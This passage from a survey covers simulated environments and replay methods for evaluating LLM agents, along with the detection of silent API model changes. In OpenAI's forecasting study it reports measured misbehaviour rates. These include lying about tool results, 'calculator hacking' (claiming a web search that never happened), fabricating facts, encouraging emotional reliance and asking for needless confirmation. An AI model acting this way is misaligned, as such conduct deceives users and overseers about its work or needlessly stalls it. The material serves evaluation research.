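In the simulation in the first row, the agent succeeded 97% of the time, which is close to its real success rate of 93% and slightly closer than the 88% from Trace2Env. But almost none of the command sequences the agent produced in that simulation worked in the real game. A developer who compared only the success rates would have wrongly considered the simulation accurate.

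One error may explain much of this failure. In an example from the study, the agent tried to set down a tissue box with the command "put", which ALFWorld doesn't recognise. The prompted model replied that the box was now in place, and its later replies were consistent with that. Trace2Env replied that nothing had happened, and the agent then found the correct command, "move". Most ALFWorld tasks end with placing an object somewhere, so a simulation that accepts the wrong command for placing objects could make nearly every run useless.

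The 3% understates how often the agent would succeed in the real game, where it completed 93 of 100 tasks. Re-entering a fixed list of commands gives it no chance to notice an error message and try something else, a limitation that offline replay shares. The test is better suited to finding out whether the agent learns working commands from the simulation. On that measure, Trace2Env's advantage in ALFWorld is far too large to be chance. ScienceWorld had only 40 tasks, so the gap between 60% and 45% is only six tasks and could easily be luck.

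Long and colleagues also tested how much recorded material the method needs. In a simulation of a computer terminal, a judge scored each predicted reply against the real one from 0 to 100. The scores were unstable with 5 to 15 recorded runs, then rose from 64.9 with 20 runs to 66.4 with 36. Adding recorded examples to a bare list of commands and state variables helped more than adding general rules, which had no benefit on their own.

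### Ranking agents from records

A developer choosing among several agents may only need to know which is best. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) fits a simulation to records of one agent and uses it to rank others that weren't in the records. The paper tests this method on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, a simulated shopping site and a question-answering task.

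A *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible result remains, in this case a list of numbers that represents the environment's next response. The agent reads this list through an adapter and chooses an action. The diffusion model then generates the following response, and another part of the system predicts the reward. The agent's estimated score is the average total reward over many such runs.

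In six comparisons, the rank correlation between estimated and real scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 and averaged 0.82. A correlation of 1 means both sets of scores put the agents in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The best of the standard methods averaged 0.48. Ordinary importance weighting averaged −0.61, so it tended to put the agents in reverse order. Its weights spanned up to 30 orders of magnitude, as expected with long runs and free text.

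The correlations are less impressive than they look, because five of the six comparisons had only five agents each, all versions of a single agent that took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions at random. With five agents, a correlation of 0.90 means that two neighbours in the ranking swapped places, and a random ordering would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Ranking the agents from least to most random would probably have worked well too. The sixth comparison pooled versions of two differently trained agents, ten in all, and had a correlation of 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 1.00.

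As Liu and colleagues point out, these correlations don't measure whether the estimated scores themselves are right. Their method could distort the scores because it steers each simulated response towards futures in which the agent's own later actions are likely, whereas a real website's response to a click doesn't depend on what the agent would do next. The steering did improve the ranking in their tests, and without it the correlation for the shopping site fell from 0.90 to 0.30. The researchers suggest using the simulation to choose which agents to test live, then running a small number of live tests on those that rank highest or are hardest to separate. This seems sensible, since live tests would correct the estimates for the agents that matter most.

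### Training with a fictional search engine

The best evidence for simulated training comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026). The team trained language models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to imitate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and search engines. It then used the larger, 397-billion-parameter model to train a search agent.

In the final test, WideSearch, the agent had to collect facts from the real web and arrange them in a table. The score, item F1, combines the share of the agent's entries that were correct with the share of the required entries that it found. Before training, the agent scored 34.0%. Over the first 60 training steps, its score reached 50.3% with the simulation, compared with 45.6% for an agent trained with a live search engine.

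Search was also the environment that the models imitated worst. On the team's own benchmark, the best score for simulating search results was 37.8 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for software engineering. For training, however, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds rather than trying to reproduce the real web. Each world had a database of several hundred invented facts, such as a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029, so the agent couldn't answer from memory or pick up false beliefs about real products.

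The team also instructed the simulator to leave the full answer out of the previews in its search results, so the agent had to open pages to find what it needed. Its use of the page-reading tool rose from 2.5 to 4 calls per task. With the live search engine, calls fell from 2.5 to 1.5 because the previews often contained enough. Opening more pages probably helped on WideSearch, which rewards complete tables, but it might only waste time on simple questions with one answer.

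The comparison has two other limits. No real search engine could answer questions about invented worlds, so the live training must have used different questions, which could explain some of the difference. The comparison also covers only the first 60 steps, so the live agent might have caught up later. Still, the simulated training raised the score by 16 points on a test with real web pages, and by 4 points for a much larger agent that already scored 70%.

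The benefit of simulation depended on how the team used it. For agents that operate software tools, simulation without special instructions changed the score on one benchmark from 32.4% to 31.5% and on another from 21.5% to 24.6%, which the team doesn't consider a meaningful gain. When the instructions described the hidden state of the environment and added problems such as tool errors and incomplete results, the scores rose to 36.1% and 33.8%. The quality of the simulator also mattered. In simulated office and computer tasks, training with a specialised model as the simulator raised one score from 47.9 to 55.0, while training with a general Qwen model gave 47.8.

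### Why a good training simulation can give wrong scores

A training simulation has to reward changes to the policy that also help in the real system. It doesn't have to match how often each situation occurs, and making a rare problem more common can help by giving the policy more practice with it. Suppose a tool fails in 1% of real tasks, but the developer makes it fail in 30% of simulated ones. Training might then raise the policy's success rate from 20% to 70% when the tool fails, while leaving it at 80% when the tool works.

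| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success in the simulation | 62% | 77% |
| Success in real use | 79.4% | 79.9% |

The policy learned a useful skill by training in the simulation, and the improvement is real. But the simulated scores are too low both before and after training, and the simulated gain of 15 points is thirty times the real gain.

In this example the developer can correct the scores because she chose the failure rate. She can measure success separately with and without a tool failure, then combine the two figures in the real proportions of 1 to 99. She needs records or live calls to find those proportions, and the simulated failures have to be about as hard to handle as real ones. She can't make this correction for errors she doesn't know about, such as a simulated game that accepts a command the real one rejects.

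Simulations used for training and for measurement need different tests. For training, it is enough to run the finished policy on the real system and compare it with the starting policy, as the Qwen Team did. For measurement, a researcher has to compare simulated and real scores for several policies. These should include some produced by training, because they may exploit the simulation's errors.

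When a policy's success rate is near 60%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 live exchanges. Those exchanges score that policy without any simulation, so a simulation reduces the number of live exchanges needed only if it is also accurate for policies that haven't been tested live. To check this, researchers should leave a few live-tested policies out of the fitting and compare the simulation's predictions with their live scores.

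## Evidence from deployed models: forecasts by replay and changes over time

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used prefix replay to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, then measured its behaviour after release. They didn't train a policy on the replayed conversations, but the comparison is still relevant to training. GPT-5.4 had to continue conversations that GPT-5.2 had shaped, as a new policy does when it learns from an old policy's histories. The forecast errors therefore include the error caused by using another model's histories.

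### The forecasts and the outcomes

The method has four steps:

1. The unreleased model writes the next response in a random sample of recent conversations, each cut off after a user's turn.
2. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
3. A language model with fixed instructions labels each response for every behaviour on the list. The share of responses with a label is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
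4. After release, the same labelling procedure runs on real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excluded API calls, so the measured rates may not apply to a developer's own software.

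For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 behaviours. They filed their first forecasts before its release on 6 March, improved the set-up after the release, and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Six of the 20 show how much the accuracy varied (rates are per 100,000 responses):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
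| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the replay predicted. The replay's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast.

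Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). They were closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but the researchers' scoring rule gives common behaviours more weight, and the large error on fabricated facts offset the success on tools. The forecasts were closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. This difference arises partly because assuming no change is bound to work well for behaviours that hardly changed, but nobody knows beforehand which behaviours those will be.

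Across three releases, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecast and 0.87 for a forecast of no change. Both forecasts have a median error of about a factor of 1.5.

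The replay was better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common than OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused misbehaviour in the past. The researchers compared the two on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, and 13 of the 27 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay got the direction right for 12 of those 13, and the usual test for 7. Only four of the 13 changes came with GPT-5.4, and the replay got all four right. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the usual test 9 times.

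The predicted direction of change comes from comparing two simulated rates, so errors that affect both models partly cancel. For hateful content, the replay gave 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 17.8 and 39.0. The replay underestimated both rates but correctly predicted an increase. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to compare two policies in the same replay and doesn't need their exact success rates.

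### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can miss because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay software runs the model differently from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. For each behaviour, they then had three rates:

- **A:** GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast
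- **B:** GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations
- **C:** GPT-5.4 in real use

Only the recorded context differs between A and B, and only the environment differs between B and C. The total error factor is the product of the two:

C/A = (B/A) × (C/B)

If the rates are 10, 15 and 60 per 100,000, the context accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 4, so the real rate is six times the forecast. If the rates are 10, 15 and 10, the two factors happen to cancel, and the forecast is right only by luck.

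The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the total error was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was replay software that differed from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this, but the forecasts above predate the fix.

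Once her two-step policy is in use, the developer with the maths problems could run the same test by taking the first answers from live exchanges and sending the check requests again through her training software. Suppose checks repair 40% of wrong answers in the training software but only 25% in live use. Because the model and first answers are the same, the age of her records can't be the reason for the gap. She should look for a difference in the software, such as a missing system prompt or a shorter maximum answer length.

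The factor of 2.5 is reassuring about using recorded context, but it applies to a single next response from closely related models. Over several turns, the new model would also influence what users write. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. The study also didn't train GPT-5.4 on the replay. Training a policy on the replay would favour responses that the replay scores too highly, so the errors could be larger.

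Records can also lose accuracy while a model is still in use. In the median case, the rate of a behaviour varied more within one deployment than between neighbouring deployments. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

GPT-5.2 was about as likely to classify a replayed conversation as an evaluation as it was a real one. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. But in the replay, GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment, so this result doesn't show whether a new model would recognise that an older one wrote the earlier turns.

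### Replaying work that involves tools

A coding agent's response can involve hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that may have changed since the recording. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the forecast is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools while GPT-5.5 continued coding sessions that OpenAI's employees had started with GPT-5.4. They drew on about 120,000 sessions.

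The tool simulator had four aids:

- the rest of the original session, so that it could repeat a recorded result when the agent issued the same command
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of commands and replies from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and picked the one it judged to be real. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

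The judge and the simulator were the same model, so they may have had the same blind spots. A plausible reply can also be wrong, as happened in the simulated household game. The copy of the code prevents such mistakes for commands that depend only on that copy. The original session is less helpful when the new model takes a different path, and Gonuguntla's branches suggest that this often happens early.

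Comparing simulated and real misbehaviour rates gives more direct evidence. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at close to its real rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the simulated rates as only just within the margin of error. The same set-up predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the published results don't include real rates for GPT-5.5.

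### Old public conversations and rare behaviours

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 WildChat conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

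*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. Old conversations could elicit a new fault. GPT-5.1 was the first model known for calculator hacking, and it did this about as often on WildChat's prompts as in real use. But the errors were large. 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is precise enough to distinguish common faults from rare ones but not to compare two similar policies. For six faults related to tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. Two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work.

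Even with recent data, OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 responses would miss a behaviour that occurs at that rate 37% of the time. Forecasts just above the limit are also imprecise. The forecast for extremist content was 1.3 per 100,000, or two or three cases in 200,000 responses, but the actual rate was 4.6 per 100,000.

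The detection limit is higher for behaviours that nobody knows to look for. The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. Williams and colleagues calculate that it should have found any that occurred more than about once in 35,000 responses. Their calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. The only supporting example is calculator hacking, which the audit found when the researchers ran it retrospectively on simulated GPT-5.1 responses.

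### Models that change behind a fixed name

OpenAI knew when it was replacing GPT-5.2, but developers who call a model through an API may not know that it has changed. Sometimes they have agreed to changes in advance. Google Cloud offers names that always point to the latest stable Gemini model, and Microsoft lets customers choose automatic updates to a new default version. Developers can avoid these updates by requesting a fixed version, but a provider can also change what it serves under that version's name.

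In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 *endpoints* (each one model served by one provider) for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the prompt "x" and asked for one token of output, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities fluctuate even between identical requests, so they compared averages over neighbouring 24-hour periods and counted a change only if the difference was far outside the endpoint's normal range.

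The audit found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes happen at random at that rate, a pool has a 35% chance of being out of date after six months. The risk depends on the provider. The audit found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, where the average rate would have produced about six. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with publicly available weights. A developer can avoid the problem with these models by running her own copy.

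Nobody confirmed these changes. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its text alone. The method uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost tied at temperature 0, so repeated requests return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

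They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, using up to five such prompts for each, and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year across all eight, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 audit. But the audits used different tests on different endpoints, so the comparison doesn't show that changes have become more frequent.

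Earlier work on drift is less relevant to this problem. As Chauvin and colleagues point out in their 2025 audit, a 2023 study of ChatGPT compared versions that were openly different. A later project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because of the $5 daily cost.

Some faults affect only part of the traffic. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. If such a fault lowered accuracy by 20 points on the affected requests, average accuracy would fall by only about 3 points.

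### Testing whether a pool is out of date

A change in a model may not affect the developer's results. The 2025 method can detect a single step of further training, which might leave every success rate in her table almost the same. She can test whether those rates have changed as follows:

1. She picks 100 of her 600 prompts at random and collects 20 new answers to each, with the original settings. This takes 2,000 calls.
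2. For each prompt, she takes the absolute difference between the stored success rate and the new one. She then averages the 100 differences.
3. To see what chance alone would produce, she pools the 40 marks for each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of 20 and calculates the average difference again. She repeats this 1,000 times.
4. If the real average difference is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the success rates have probably changed.

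Chauvin and colleagues use the same measure for multiple-choice questions in their 2025 study.

Suppose an update raises the success rate from 50% to 65% on half of the prompts and lowers it from 65% to 50% on the other half. The overall rate stays at 57.5%, so comparing overall averages would not reveal the change. With 20 answers per prompt in each group, the average absolute difference per prompt would be about 17.7 points. Random splits would give about 12.6 points, with a standard deviation of about one point, so the test would almost certainly detect the change. Without the random splits, a researcher might take a difference of 12 points as evidence of a change, although chance alone can produce it.

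She should also compare the overall averages, because a small shift in the same direction on every prompt is easier to see there. In this example, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so she would probably detect a shift of 4 or 5 points.

The random choice of prompts in the first step is essential because, if she tested only the instructions her trained policy prefers, the winner's curse would look like a decline in the model. In the earlier example with three equally good instructions, new answers would show a drop from 69% to 60% even if the model hadn't changed.

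To check whether the policy's choices are still right, she can pick 33 problems at random and send each with all three instructions, 99 prompts in total. The model may have become worse with every instruction while the best instruction has stayed the same. If so, her scores are out of date, but her policy may still be good.

Repeating 2,000 calls every day would be expensive. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring with 100 multiple-choice questions would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for their single-token test. They suggest using the cheaper test to detect changes and investigating further when it finds one. *You've Changed*, also from 2025, looks for model updates in generated text, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) checks whether a provider serves the open-weight model it claims to.

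### Announced retirements

Providers also retire models with public notice. OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, and on 14 October that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as retiring on 30 November, with notice given on 30 September, and Claude Opus 4.5 as retiring on 22 January 2027, with notice given on 23 November. These notice periods ranged from 60 days to six months.

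During the notice period, the developer can call both the old model and its replacement. OpenAI recommends running representative requests on both before switching. This is also usually her last chance to fill gaps in the old model's record, such as the checks and retries missing from her table.

A replacement model may not accept the settings she used for the old recordings. Anthropic removed temperature and two other sampling settings from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes any of them returns an error. Earlier API versions reject non-default values on Claude 4.7 and later models. If her pool compares answers at several temperatures, she can't repeat that comparison on those models. She also can't monitor them with the test based on near-ties at temperature 0.
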